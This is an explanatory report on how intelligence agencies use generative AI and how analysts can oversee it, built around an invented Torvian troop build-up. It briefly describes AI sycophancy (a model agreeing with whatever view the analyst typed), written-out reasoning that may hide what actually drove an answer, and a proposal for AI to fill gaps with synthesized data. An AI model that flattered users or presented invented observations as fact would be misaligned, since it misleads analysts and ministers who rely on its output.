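# Human Oversight of Generative AI in Intelligence Analysis

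## What intelligence analysts do and how they now use generative AI

Intelligence analysts turn collected information into assessments that help decision-makers act under uncertainty. Since about 2023, intelligence agencies have been giving analysts generative AI, software that produces new text, images or other content from patterns learned in training data. Analysts mostly use large language models (LLMs), which produce text. An LLM can summarise a week of reporting, translate a document, propose explanations for an event or draft a paragraph of a finished assessment. Human oversight is a person's ability and duty to check, correct, reject and answer for what such a system produces. The checks an overseer has to make depend on what the analyst must deliver and to whom.

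### The analyst's product

Martin, a counterintelligence analyst writing under a pen name in the CIA's journal, describes intelligence as a form of delegation in *ai and expertise*. Decision-makers rely on an intelligence service to observe what they can't, such as another government's deliberations or an enemy's missile site, and to do much of the interpretation. As a result, the reader of an assessment can rarely check it. An analyst who passes part of the interpretation on to a model adds a second delegation, which the reader can see even less of.

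In an invented case, Torvia moves troops in March towards the river that forms its border with Selland. The defence minister of a country allied to Selland asks whether Torvia will attack. The analyst has five pieces of reporting.

| Source | Content | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images, 3 and 9 March | Armoured vehicles at the Dresk rail yard, 30 km from the border, rose from about 60 to about 200. No field hospital is visible. | Cloud hid the southern third of the site. |
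| Torvian defence ministry statement, 5 March | The troops are taking part in the yearly exercise Winter Shield, which ends on 28 March. | Torvia would say this in any case, and last year's exercise involved half as many vehicles. |
| Intercepted call, 8 March | A Torvian supply officer orders fuel for twelve days. | The officer does not name the units. |
| Human source, 10 March | Torvia has cancelled leave in two brigades until the end of April. | The source heard it from a relative and has a mixed record. |
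| Social media videos, 7 to 11 March | Trains carry bridging equipment towards the border. | Nobody has confirmed when or where people filmed them. |

On 12 March the analyst sends the minister a two-page assessment. It opens with a key judgement, a main conclusion stated with a probability and a level of confidence:

> Torvia is unlikely to attack Selland in the next 60 days. The build-up is most likely meant to pressure Selland before the border talks in April. We have moderate confidence in this judgement, because our view of the Dresk site is incomplete and our only report on the brigades' leave is second-hand.

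In the rest, the analyst sets out the evidence, weighs three explanations (an exercise, pressure before the talks, preparation for an attack) and lists what would change their mind, such as a field hospital at Dresk or ammunition moving forward. The minister may use those two pages to decide whether to send troops to Selland, so overestimating or underestimating the threat could have serious consequences.

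### From the minister's question to the minister's desk

Textbooks describe this work as a cycle of five stages. In tasking, officials turn the minister's question into requirements, such as new images of Dresk. Collection gathers satellite images (geospatial intelligence), intercepted communications (signals intelligence), reports from recruited sources (human intelligence), and publicly or commercially available information (open-source intelligence, or OSINT). Processing makes this material usable. For example, a linguist translates the supply officer's call and an imagery specialist counts vehicles. Analysis produces the assessment, and dissemination gets it to the minister, whose next question starts the cycle again. In practice, the stages overlap and analysts go back to ask collectors for more. The cycle is still useful for tracing how an error passes from one stage to the next. If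 the translation of the intercepted call turns "two days" into "twelve days", the analyst receives the wrong number as fact.

Intelligence agencies used machines in the processing stage long before they used LLMs. The National Security Agency (NSA), which collects American signals intelligence, has a language programme that identifies speakers and translates more than 90 languages, according to an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, an outlet for former national security officials. Analysts use it to find the small share of relevant communications among the millions intercepted. In an explainer, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite imagery, compares such traditional AI to highly specialised tools, each built for a specific task.

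LLMs can do work from later stages of the intelligence cycle than older tools could. As a Just Security discussion of surveillance law notes, they can synthesise thousands of documents and interpret slang or allusive language. They can also use knowledge from their training to interpret messages that older tools could read only in isolation. A model that reads the supply officer's call alongside the leave report and suggests what the two mean together is doing part of the analysis, not just preparing material for it.

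The speed-up is uneven, though. The Cipher Brief's contributor argues that an analyst may now get machine-generated correlations in seconds, then wait hours or days for other agencies to coordinate, for someone to validate the sources, or for a manager to approve the product. The contributor gives no measurements, but the argument is plausible. It matters for oversight because, if drafting takes minutes and checking still takes a day, people will want to shorten the checking.

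### What American standards require

Finished analysis in the United States must meet Intelligence Community Directive 203. Congress called for common analytic standards in 2004, after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the agencies' mistaken judgment that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. The directive followed in 2007, and the Director of National Intelligence revised it in 2015. It is meant to hold all agencies' products to one set of standards and give reviewers a common basis for grading them.

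Under the directive, analysis must be objective, independent of political considerations, timely and grounded in all available sources. It must also meet nine standards of tradecraft, the profession's word for its working methods. Applied to Torvia, they look like this:

- The analyst describes how good the sources are, including the fact that the leave report is hearsay.
- The analyst explains the uncertainty in the main judgements, using a fixed scale of probability words.
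- The text keeps what the sources reported apart from what the analyst assumed or concluded.
- The analyst considers alternatives, here the exercise and the attack.
- The product addresses what matters to the minister, including the implications.
- The argument is clear and logical.
- If last week's assessment took a different view, the analyst explains the change.
- The judgements are accurate.
- Maps or charts appear where they help.

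A reviewer can check most of these by reading the text. Accuracy is the exception, since nobody will know until May whether Torvia attacked. This matters more when an LLM does some of the drafting, because a model can easily produce a paragraph with a source description, an alternative and a correct probability word in the right places, and the source description may still be wrong. Good form used to be at least weak evidence that someone had done the thinking, and it is weaker evidence now that a model can produce it.

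### How an LLM produces text

An LLM works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats the computation on the lengthened text. The probability of a whole passage of *n* tokens is therefore the product of the probabilities of the single steps:

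$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}P(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Suppose the text so far is "The Torvian units at Dresk are preparing for". The model might give "an" a probability of 0.45, "a" 0.20 and "war" 0.05 (the numbers are invented). If the software picks "an", both "exercise" and "attack" become likely next words. Because the software usually picks words partly by chance, the same question can produce different answers.

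The probabilities come from training. Developers run the model over a very large amount of text and adjust billions of internal numbers, called weights, so that the token that came next in the text gets a higher probability. They then train it further on human ratings of its answers and on tasks with checkable results, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. Newer models also write out long intermediate reasoning before they answer, and many can run searches or calculations as they work. All of this has made models much more accurate, but the basic procedure has no step that checks a finished sentence against the world, so the model writes false sentences in the same confident prose as true ones.

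The training data also contains nothing about Dresk on 9 March, because the images are secret and newer than the data. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) addresses this by retrieving documents for the model to use in its answer. In a common version, software splits the agency's reports into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts the analyst's question in the same way, finds the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's, and gives them to the model with the question. The model then writes its answer from those passages and can cite them.

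The analyst gains current material and something to check the answer against. But the search can miss a relevant passage, for instance because the report uses the term "medical tents" and the analyst asked about a field hospital, and the model then answers without it. The model can also misread a passage that the search did find, or add a detail from elsewhere. A citation shows the analyst where to look, but doesn't guarantee that the passage supports the sentence.

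### Errors of the model and errors of the analyst

Hallucination is AI output that is stated as fact but is false or not supported by the sources the model was given. For example, a model asked to summarise the five Torvian reports might write that satellite images show a field hospital at Dresk. None of the reports contains this claim, but it fits the events they describe, and a field hospital is one of the signs that would change the key judgement.

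Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the view its user has expressed or implied. For example, an analyst types that this looks like Winter Shield again, and the model replies that the evidence points to an exercise. A colleague who suggests to the same model that an attack is coming may also get agreement.

Analysts have their own biases. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, interpret and remember information in ways that favour what one already believes. The analyst who expects an exercise dismisses the cancelled leave as gossip but treats the ministry's statement as informative, though both have obvious weaknesses. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. For example, a tool reports 80 vehicles at Dresk, and the analyst puts that figure in the draft despite having seen an image that shows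 far more.

In practice these errors reinforce each other. An analyst who leans towards the exercise explanation asks a leading question, gets a sycophantic answer containing an invented detail, and has little inclination to check the detail because it supports that explanation.

### What agencies have in use

Osiris, which the CIA built for open-source material, is the most widely used analytic tool that American officials have discussed. It uses LLMs to summarise large volumes of public information, and analysts can ask it follow-up questions through a chatbot, according to The Cipher Brief. *Agentic AI Use Cases in the IC* (Collins, 2026), an article in a trade publication, reported that all 18 US intelligence agencies were using it by August 2026. Open sources were the natural place to start because the material is plentiful and unclassified. In the Torvian case, Osiris could help with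 the ministry's statement and the videos, but the intercept and the human source's report are not the kind of material it was built for.

A model that handles secret material has to run on a network cleared to hold it, and that took longer. Microsoft announced in May 2024 that it was offering OpenAI's GPT-4 for top-secret networks, but the product still needed accreditation (Fortune, 2024). The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which serves the Pentagon and military commands, introduced its own chatbot, ChatDIA, on a small scale in autumn 2025 and expanded it that December. Breaking Defense's *DIA centralizes AI efforts with Digital Modernization Accelerator* describes it as the first such chatbot on the Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communications System, the top-secret network that the agencies share. Major General Robert Kinney, the DIA's chief AI officer, presents ChatDIA as one of several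 quick wins meant to overcome staff resistance. War Room's *Modernizing the DIA with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an Army War College podcast, emphasizes everyday processes and time-consuming administrative work and does not suggest replacing analysts.

The figures for GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general portal, are much bigger. It opened in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini, and at the end of August 2026 it added versions of ChatGPT and Grok that are allowed to handle sensitive but unclassified information. MeriTalk reported that by then 1.7 million of the department's more than 3 million people had used the portal. Less than four weeks later, Graham (2026) reported more than 2 million users in a single week, which is higher than that running total. Either use grew very quickly or the two counts measure different things. Neither count separates intelligence analysts from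 other users, or drafting an assessment from tidying up an email.

A few products now go out with very little human work in them. In June 2025 Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of the NGA, announced that the agency had begun putting AI-generated products in a template with the words "machine-generated GEOINT". Breaking Defense reported him as saying that "no human hands" took part in applying the template or sending the product out. The agency works mainly from imagery, where a claim can be fairly narrow. A second look at the picture can settle how many vehicles stand at Dresk, at least where there is no cloud, but it can't settle what Torvia intends.

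The extent of human involvement is less clear in the CIA's case. In a speech on 9 April 2026, its deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that the agency had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to Government Executive's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) reported that no human had been involved. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, which relied on Politico, called the report fully autonomous. The difference matters because an officer could still have reviewed a report drafted by a model, whereas a report produced without human involvement had no human oversight. Government Executive's more cautious account is safer to rely on. Given the NGA's practice in 2025, "first" can only mean first at the CIA.

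Ellis also said the CIA had more than 300 AI projects in 2025. That figure includes data processing and translation, so it covers far more than generative AI for analysts, and it does not separate trials from tools in daily use.

### What they have announced

In the same speech, Ellis described AI "co-workers" that the CIA plans to build into all of its analytic platforms, within two years according to Semafor. Ellis said they will not do the analysts' thinking but will "help draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts against tradecraft standards". They would also sort incoming material and flag trends. This is a version of the co-pilot arrangement, in which AI assists with parts of the analysis while a human analyst directs the work and is responsible for the result. Having AI help draft key judgements is in some tension with leaving the thinking to analysts, because the drafting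 can involve much of the thinking. In the Torvian assessment, the key judgement is three sentences long, and most of the thinking went into choosing the words "unlikely" and "moderate".

Ellis expects that within a decade officers will manage teams of AI agents, systems that carry out several steps of a task on their own, and that the CIA will treat AI as an "autonomous mission partner". *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the agency's director, John Ratcliffe, argued in June that it cannot wait for a risk-free approach because none exists. CIA analysts are still experimenting with how to evaluate, validate and cite AI output, according to The Cipher Brief's summary of Ellis's remarks.

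The DIA is heading the same way. In August 2026 it was partway through a 90-day effort to build a common AI platform and was adopting the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside data and software. Kinney hoped to build agents over the following year, and later agents that interact with one another, such as one that manages collection working with another in the operations staff. For irreversible actions such as firing weapons, Kinney wants a human "in the loop" to approve each step. Where more risk is acceptable, a human "on the loop" could supervise and intervene, according to DefenseScoop's *DIA’s artificial intelligence chief envisions ‘agent-to-agents’ interactions that support military operations* (2026). An assessment doesn't fit neatly into either group, because the analyst can correct it later, but a minister may already have moved troops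 based on it.

The DIA plans to try agents on its older data before giving them mission work, according to *Maj. Gen. Robert Kinney on DIA's AI Sprint, MCP Adoption* (Edwards, 2026). Kinney also told GovCIO Media that the agency, like the federal government in general, is in "the very early stages". In May, the NGA's new director announced a blueprint for becoming an "AI first organization", with every employee ready to work alongside machines (Breaking Defense, 2026).

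The NSA's AI trials and plans are easy to mistake for tools its analysts already use. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August that the agency wants access to all commercial models. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) noted that "access" could mean anything from using a company's service to testing a model's security. The NSA is already experimenting with Anthropic's Mythos, but for cyber work. It is testing the defences of US military networks and evaluating how well the model finds weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Help for analysts who sift the agency's huge stores of data was still a prospect in September, when its cybersecurity chief said that jobs now taking days or weeks would go "much faster" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*). Kosiba promised that a human would always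 "double-, triple-check" the models' output for compliance with the law, but an analyst could handle the Torvian intercept legally and still misread it.

Agencies can also lose access to a model. Parts of the NSA temporarily lost Mythos 5 during a dispute between Anthropic and the administration over export controls, and the Pentagon has designated the company a supply-chain risk because it would not lift certain restrictions on military use. Ellis wants the CIA to buy from several vendors for this reason. The model analysts use may therefore change from one month to the next while the interface stays the same, and what they have learned about the old model's mistakes may not apply to the new one.

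### Britain and other allies

In September 2024, Richard Moore and William Burns, then the heads of MI6 (Britain's foreign intelligence service) and the CIA, wrote jointly in the *Financial Times* that both services were using generative AI for tasks such as summarising, generating ideas and finding key information in large amounts of data. Their article was the fullest public statement on MI6's use of AI, but it did not name the tools. NATO announced in April 2025 that it had bought a version of the Maven Smart System from the American company Palantir for its operational command. The platform combines LLMs with other machine learning to bring intelligence together and to support planning and targeting. An allied officer following the build-up at Dresk could therefore meet the same kinds of error in a NATO system as in a national one.

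## Deciding which parts of the analysis to hand to AI

The CIA's planned "co-workers" and the DIA's chatbot leave a human analyst in charge, at least formally. Devanny, Dylan and Grossfeld, all at King's College London, made an early argument for that arrangement in their 2023 paper *Generative AI and Intelligence Assessment*. They wanted analysts to use LLMs to build timelines, summarise long texts, write first drafts, search old reports for assumptions that nobody questions any more, and argue against draft judgements. But they wanted an experienced analyst to direct all of this work, with the model as co-pilot, because they thought the stakes were too high for any other arrangement for now.

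Their conclusion rests on five premises:

- Analysts have tacit knowledge that models lack.
- Models derive their output from existing material.
- Nobody can see how a model reached its answer.
- Professional analysis needs an audit trail.
- Policymakers with a chatbot may bypass the analysts altogether.

All five were reasonable in 2023, when the authors were trying out ChatGPT and Google's Bard. They have not aged equally well.

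### Tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is what people know from experience and can't fully write down. An analyst who has covered Torvia for fifteen years may sense that a ministry statement is odd without being able to say which word seems wrong. Devanny and colleagues connect this with what the philosopher Isaiah Berlin called a "sense of reality", the empathetic understanding historians use to make sense of people's actions. They hope AI will free analysts' time for work that draws on it.

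If this knowledge matters as much as the argument requires, experienced people should predict political events better than models do. Forecasting contests offer a way to find out. The organisers ask for the probability of an event, wait for the outcome, and score the answers. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome:

$$B=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-o_i)^2$$

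Here *N* is the number of questions, $p_i$ is the forecast for question *i*, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If the analyst puts the chance of a Torvian attack at 0.3 and no attack comes, the score for that question is 0.09. If Torvia does attack, the score is 0.49. Someone who answers 0.5 to every question scores 0.25, as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) points out, so a forecaster who scores above 0.25 would have done better by answering 0.5 every time.

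The Brier score also rewards honesty. If the true probability of an event is *q* and the forecaster says *p*, the expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q)$$

which is lowest when *p* equals *q*. A forecaster who shades the number to sound bold or careful can expect to lose by it.

### What the contests have found

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting tournaments. In 2024 the superforecasters were ahead. *Foresight Arena* (2026) lists their Brier score from that time as 0.096 (lower is better), compared with 0.122 for the best LLM when it could see a crowd's forecast and 0.136 when it couldn't.

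Models on ForecastBench predict events that haven't happened yet, so the answers can't be in their training data, as Epoch AI notes. By contrast, according to *AI Forecasting in 2026*, many earlier claims that AI had matched superforecasters relied on questions whose answers were already known, and a model may have seen those answers. Half of a system's ForecastBench score comes from "market" questions, which the organisers take from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. The other half comes from "dataset" questions, which software generates from sources such as share prices and a database of armed conflicts.

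By July 2026 the gap between AI systems and superforecasters had likely closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into sub-questions, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. Its accuracy did not differ significantly from the superforecasters' (p = 0.41), and neither did that of systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

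The comparison is weakest on the human side, because the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024 and the institute uses a statistical extrapolation to cover the two years since. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* criticizes the comparison at length. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but some of its objections are good. The superforecasters worked mostly alone, although teams do better, and they rarely updated their forecasts. Some "market" questions concerned football goals or record temperatures. GPT-4.5's forecasts had once correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it was shown, so a high score might reflect little more than copying.

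*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, examined whether AI systems score well on market questions by copying the market price. It uses the Brier Index, a rescaled Brier score on which constant coin-flip guesses score 50% and perfect foresight scores 100% (Good Judgment, *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*). In August, repeating the market price scored 70.93 on the market questions. Superforecasters scored 4.67 points higher than that, and the best AI system scored 5.67 points higher. Neither lead over the market price was statistically significant after a correction for the 527 forecasters on the leaderboard. Copying alone would not have produced the AI system's score, but the data don't yet show that either the superforecasters or the AI system add anything to the market price.

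The forecasting platform Metaculus has a more recent human baseline because its professionals compete in the same season as the bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, gives the newest figures. The contest uses a head-to-head score instead of the Brier score. A score of zero means a team of the best bots did as well as the team of professionals, and a negative score means the bots did worse.

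| Contest | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap is statistically indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.935). For the spring, *FutureEval Spring Results* gives a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37, which also includes zero. Good Judgment's remark in July that the Metaculus professionals lead "by a large margin" no longer holds. Even so, four of the ten professionals beat every bot over the summer. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so an agency that buys an average system shouldn't expect results like those of the best ten.

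The best AI systems now forecast about as well as expert humans on public questions with a clear deadline. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, offers an explanation. A year earlier, he had argued that LLMs couldn't compete. He still thinks they lack tacit knowledge, but he now thinks it matters less than he had assumed. People often use judgement as a shortcut for analysis that would take too long, and a model can do the analysis. In half an hour it can do research that would take him a week, such as reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic.

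That removes much, but not all, of the support for the tacit-knowledge premise, at least on the question of whether Torvia will attack within 60 days. Contest questions are public, and many have a market price that forecasters can use, whereas the best evidence on Dresk is secret. Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test on American interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system matched the market while relying heavily on market trackers. Before the September 2025 cut, superforecasters were more confident than either the AI system or the market, and they were right. Two or three such cases prove little, but a minister most needs an intelligence service when the general view is wrong. The minister also needs more than a probability. As de Neufville says, people making decisions want to know why something is likely and what would change the odds. No contest has scored an explanation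 like the one that Torvia wants to apply pressure before the April talks.

### Quiz scores and realistic work

Tests of written analysis are scarcer than forecasting contests, and their results depend heavily on the task. The clearest example comes from cybersecurity, where analysts use public reports to work out who attacked whom and how. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) reports that a multiple-choice test called CyberMetric compared 25 LLMs with 30 human experts. GPT-4o scored 91.25%, while the experts averaged 72.24%. Newer models have since overtaken GPT-4o, which came out in 2024, but its score is still useful for comparison with its result on a test closer to analysts' actual work.

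*CyberThreat-Eval* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is a test based on the daily workflow of threat analysts at a large technology company. It covers sorting incoming articles, searching for more information and drafting the report. When sorting articles from short descriptions, GPT-4o accepted 99% of the relevant ones, but only 36% of the articles it accepted were relevant. When it labelled attackers' techniques using a standard catalogue, 28% of its labels were right, and it found 23% of the techniques that experts had identified. Its profiles of the attackers scored about 1.5 out of 5 for relevance and 1.1 for completeness, but its explanations of how an attack had worked scored 3.7 for relevance.

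Another LLM graded the profiles and explanations, and agreed with human experts more than 95% of the time in a validation study. But for the attacker profiles, the scores of o3-mini (a small reasoning model) and a specially trained GPT-4o agree almost to the third decimal on all six criteria. That looks like a mistake in one of the two columns of scores, so the apparent jump from the standard GPT-4o's 1.5 to o3-mini's 4.0 needs confirmation.

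Palmieri and colleagues conclude that no model reached a standard analysts would accept on the hardest tasks. That is their wording, as Chen and colleagues set no pass mark. The test included only GPT-4o, o3-mini and two specially trained variants, so it can't show how a model of late 2026 would do. It does show that a model can beat experts at a quiz about a job and still do the job poorly, so an agency should test a new model on its own analysts' work before deciding what to delegate. The agency could also check whether the gap between "how" and "who" persists. In the Torvian case, explaining how the vehicles reached Dresk is much easier than explaining what the government means to do with them.

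### Derived output, hidden reasoning and audit

AI models can produce original work. They now solve important open problems in mathematics, and a proof that no one had found before is original in any sense that should matter to an analyst. Devanny and colleagues asked whether a system that predicts words from existing text could produce anything original, or whether its results would be inherently conservative. The strong form of that doubt is now out of date, and de Neufville gives the mathematical results as one reason for changing his mind.

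The worry that AI favours conventional ideas is harder to dismiss. An analyst can't check a strange idea about Torvia's cabinet the way a mathematician can check a proof. A model asked why troops are gathering at a border will also tend to offer explanations that are common in its training data, so it may leave out a surprise attack that most people would think unlikely. It will produce ten unusual explanations on request, but a person still has to make that request and recognise which explanation is worth pursuing.

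Models' reasoning is a little more visible than it was in 2023, because many models now write out intermediate steps. These steps are useful to read, but they are also generated text and may leave out what actually determined the answer. Small changes in the wording of a question can still change the result. The premise that models can't show their reasoning holds up fairly well, but it is in tension with the premise about tacit knowledge. In the co-pilot argument, analysts are valuable because they have knowledge they can't put into words, yet models are untrustworthy because they can't show their reasoning. Perhaps the best reply is that a manager can question an analyst, knows how their past judgements turned out and can hold them responsible. A manager could also question a model and, if the agency recorded the results, know how its past judgements turned out, but could not hold it responsible.

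Analysis needs an audit trail as much as ever, but that need is no longer a clear argument against using AI. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* argues for delegating more to AI because software could record every analytic step for later inspection. Human analysts rarely remember the order in which they read reports. The log would show the model's inputs and outputs, but an auditor would still have to work out why one led to the other.

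### Policymakers who go around the analyst

The 2023 article ends by warning that any impatient official could use a chatbot to produce their own reading of the intelligence, as the Office of Special Plans in Donald Rumsfeld's Pentagon did on Iraq before the 2003 invasion. War on the Rocks traces analysts' fear of losing their readers back to at least 1989, when analysts still had secret collection largely to themselves. That fear is better founded now that the Pentagon's general AI portal is open to people who used to wait for an analyst's paper.

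This premise may be the strongest of the five today, but it doesn't clearly favour keeping the work with human analysts. The Cipher Brief's *Case for Analytic Tradecraft Reform* makes the old point that analysis is useless if it arrives too late. A minister who waits two days for an answer that a chatbot gives in a minute has a reason to skip the analyst, and a slower, more careful process strengthens that reason. The premise does support explaining to the minister what the chatbot is missing. The chatbot doesn't have the images of Dresk or the intercepted call. Its answer may also echo whatever view the minister typed in, whereas a good intelligence service is prepared to deliver unwelcome news.

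### The case for delegating more

Some writers with a CIA background think the co-pilot arrangement does not go far enough. In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, calls for a radical change in how agencies work and warns that without it they may be obsolete before they notice. In *Agile Analysis*, Schlickenmaier (2023) had argued that private companies were ending the state's monopoly on collection. Commercial satellite images had led the public discussion of Russia's preparations to invade Ukraine, and firms could even intercept signals from space. He expected the written paper to become obsolete and saw the lasting value in analysts' expertise and creativity, a view that makes drafting the obvious task to hand to AI.

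Martin's account of intelligence as delegation separates sensing from sense-making. Agencies handed much of the sensing to machines long ago, when they put cameras on satellites, and few people object. The disagreement is over handing them sense-making too. Ministers delegate sense-making because they lack the capacity to do it themselves, and they can hold the head of the service to account when an assessment is wrong. An analyst with 5,000 reports and one afternoon seems to have the same reason to delegate to a model, but cannot hold the model to account.

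*Emergent Intelligence* (Grunspan, Smith and VanderVeen, 2025), by a retired CIA officer and two of the agency's strategists, sets out the boldest plan, which has three phases. In the first, AI automates routine work and people verify its output. In the second, AI becomes a collaborator, and officers guide its hypotheses. In the third, it is a strategic partner that monitors world events and helps shape what adversaries do, while people concentrate on oversight, ethics and final decisions. The article tests none of this and acknowledges that the plan depends on substantial advances in AI.

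Two parts of the proposal should worry an analyst. The first is that in the collaborative phase AI would "synthesize new data to fill gaps". Cloud hid the southern third of the rail yard at Dresk, and an estimate of what stands there could help if the analyst clearly labels it as an estimate, but without the label it is an invented observation. The second is the shaping of adversaries, which Russo (2026) objects to in *Emergent Intelligence or Emergent Advocacy?* because it blurs the line between analysis and advocacy. A team that has spent a month trying to talk Torvia out of an attack has a stake in reporting that it succeeded.

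Advocates of delegation have a stronger argument when they point to the record of human analysts. *LLMs to Fill the Void* lists American failures to foresee Pearl Harbor, the Korean War, the Iranian revolution and the attacks of 11 September, and proposes LLM forecasting as the remedy. The list doesn't show how often analysts were right, and there is no evidence that a model would have done better in those cases. But analysts' actual performance is the right standard for judging a model. Analysts have also been accused of bias. In 1976 an outside panel known as Team B accused the CIA's analysts of playing down Soviet ambitions, and before the Iraq war Pentagon officials accused them of playing down Iraq's links to al-Qaeda. Many such accusations come from people who wanted a different answer. Even so, an analyst's judgement isn't neutral just because a person made it, and replacing it with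 a model's would introduce the slant of the training data instead.

A Cipher Brief contributor argues that imagery, signals and open sources suit AI because they are rich in data and measurable, while rigorous analysis and running secret agents are harder to speed up. This suggests that delegation works best where someone can check the result.

### A tool that takes part in the thinking

Debora Pfaff, a researcher at the National Intelligence University, raised a different objection in the CIA's journal in June 2026. She doubts that an analyst can hand over certain tasks and keep the thinking, as both sides so far assume. Earlier technology mostly changed the inputs to analysis, with more sensors and faster processing, and people still did the reasoning. Generative AI suggests hypotheses, selects what goes into a summary and proposes how to frame a problem. It can do this at every step, so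 it affects how the reasoning develops as well as the final answer. She calls it a co-author of analytic reasoning. The analyst, who used to interpret the material alone, now judges the AI's interpretation.

Her argument draws on the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins's theory of distributed cognition, which holds that thinking is spread across people, their tools and their surroundings. In the classic example, a ship's crew uses charts and instruments to fix the ship's position, and no one person does the whole calculation. On this theory, analysis never had a purely human stage to protect, because filing systems and colleagues had always shaped the work. AI differs from earlier tools in how much of the reasoning it can do.

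Pfaff's claim that AI cannot think or generate new knowledge is less convincing. She mentions that an LLM will give the same answer if asked, but a model's description of itself comes from its training, so it is poor evidence. The new mathematics also counts against the claim about knowledge, and it is hard to see how something incapable of thought could be a co-author of reasoning. Her main point does not depend on this claim. She offers no measurements, but anyone who has read a summary before the original will recognise the effect. If the model's summary of the five Torvian reports opens with the exercise, the analyst starts from the exercise. She also fears that junior analysts will lose the exchanges with senior colleagues that teach them judgement. The co-pilot argument depends on experienced analysts, and in ten years those will be today's juniors.

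Her objection makes it risky to sort tasks by how clerical they feel. Summarising feels clerical, and it determines what the analyst notices.

### A procedure for sorting tasks

A better way to sort tasks is by what happens when the output is wrong. An analyst can ask four questions before giving AI a task.

1. **Which systems may see the data?** This comes first because it can end the discussion. Palmieri and colleagues find that cloud services are acceptable where sensitivity and the law permit, and that otherwise the model has to run on the organisation's own machines. The question itself can be sensitive. An analyst who asks a public chatbot what a field hospital at Dresk would mean has told an outside company what the service is watching.
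2. **Can someone check the output, and how long would it take?** The analyst needs something to check against, such as an original document, and a person able to do it. If checking takes as long as the task, delegation saves nothing.
3. **What would an error cost?** A clumsy sentence in the background section costs little. A wrong number that supports the key judgement could move troops. An error that someone can correct before the minister acts is cheaper than one that surfaces afterwards.
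4. **Is there time for the check?** If not, the analyst can cut the task down, or send the output with a plain statement that nobody has checked it. What they shouldn't do is skip the check and keep quiet about it.

The answers for five common tasks look like this:

| Task | How to check it | Cost of an error | If time is short | Who does what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | A linguist compares it with the original | High for numbers, names and negations | Mark it as an unchecked machine translation | AI translates; a linguist checks every passage the assessment relies on |
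| Summarising | The analyst reads the reports; omissions are hardest to spot | High if nobody opens the originals | Summarise fewer reports | AI helps to choose what to read; the analyst reads what the assessment cites |
| Drafting | The analyst compares it with the sources and their own outline | Low for background, high for judgements | Write a shorter paper | AI drafts background and edits; the analyst writes the judgements |
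| Generating hypotheses | The analyst tests each one against the evidence | Low for a bad idea, high for a missing one | Ask anyway, since it takes minutes | The analyst makes a list, then AI adds to it |
| Making key judgements | Events settle it, often too late | Very high | State less, with lower confidence | The analyst decides; AI may give a second opinion |

All of the Torvian material except the ministry's statement and the videos needs an AI system cleared to handle secrets, whatever the task. A summary is as sensitive as the most sensitive report it draws on.

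Translation is the easiest of the five to hand over, but only if a linguist is available to check it. The Torvia analyst may not read Torvian, in which case they can't tell from the English whether the supply officer said "two days" or "twelve days", since both read fluently. A linguist can check that one number in a minute or two. Nobody has time to do that for every intercepted conversation, so linguists should check the few that support a judgement.

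An analyst with five reports should read all five instead of relying on a summary. An analyst with 5,000 has little choice but to use one, and the danger is that the model will set aside relevant reports that readers of the summary never see. To check for this, the analyst can read a random sample of the rejected reports. If they read 60 and find none relevant, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the rejected reports are relevant. If the model rejected 4,000, nearly 200 relevant reports could still be among them, and one could be about the field hospital. False statements in the summary need a separate check.

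A model can draft background material, such as a paragraph on the history of a border dispute, and the analyst can check it against a reference work. The key judgement should be treated differently, because if the model's draft describes an event as "unlikely", the analyst has to find a reason to change it. The CIA's plan for its AI "co-workers" departs from the sorting above on key judgements.

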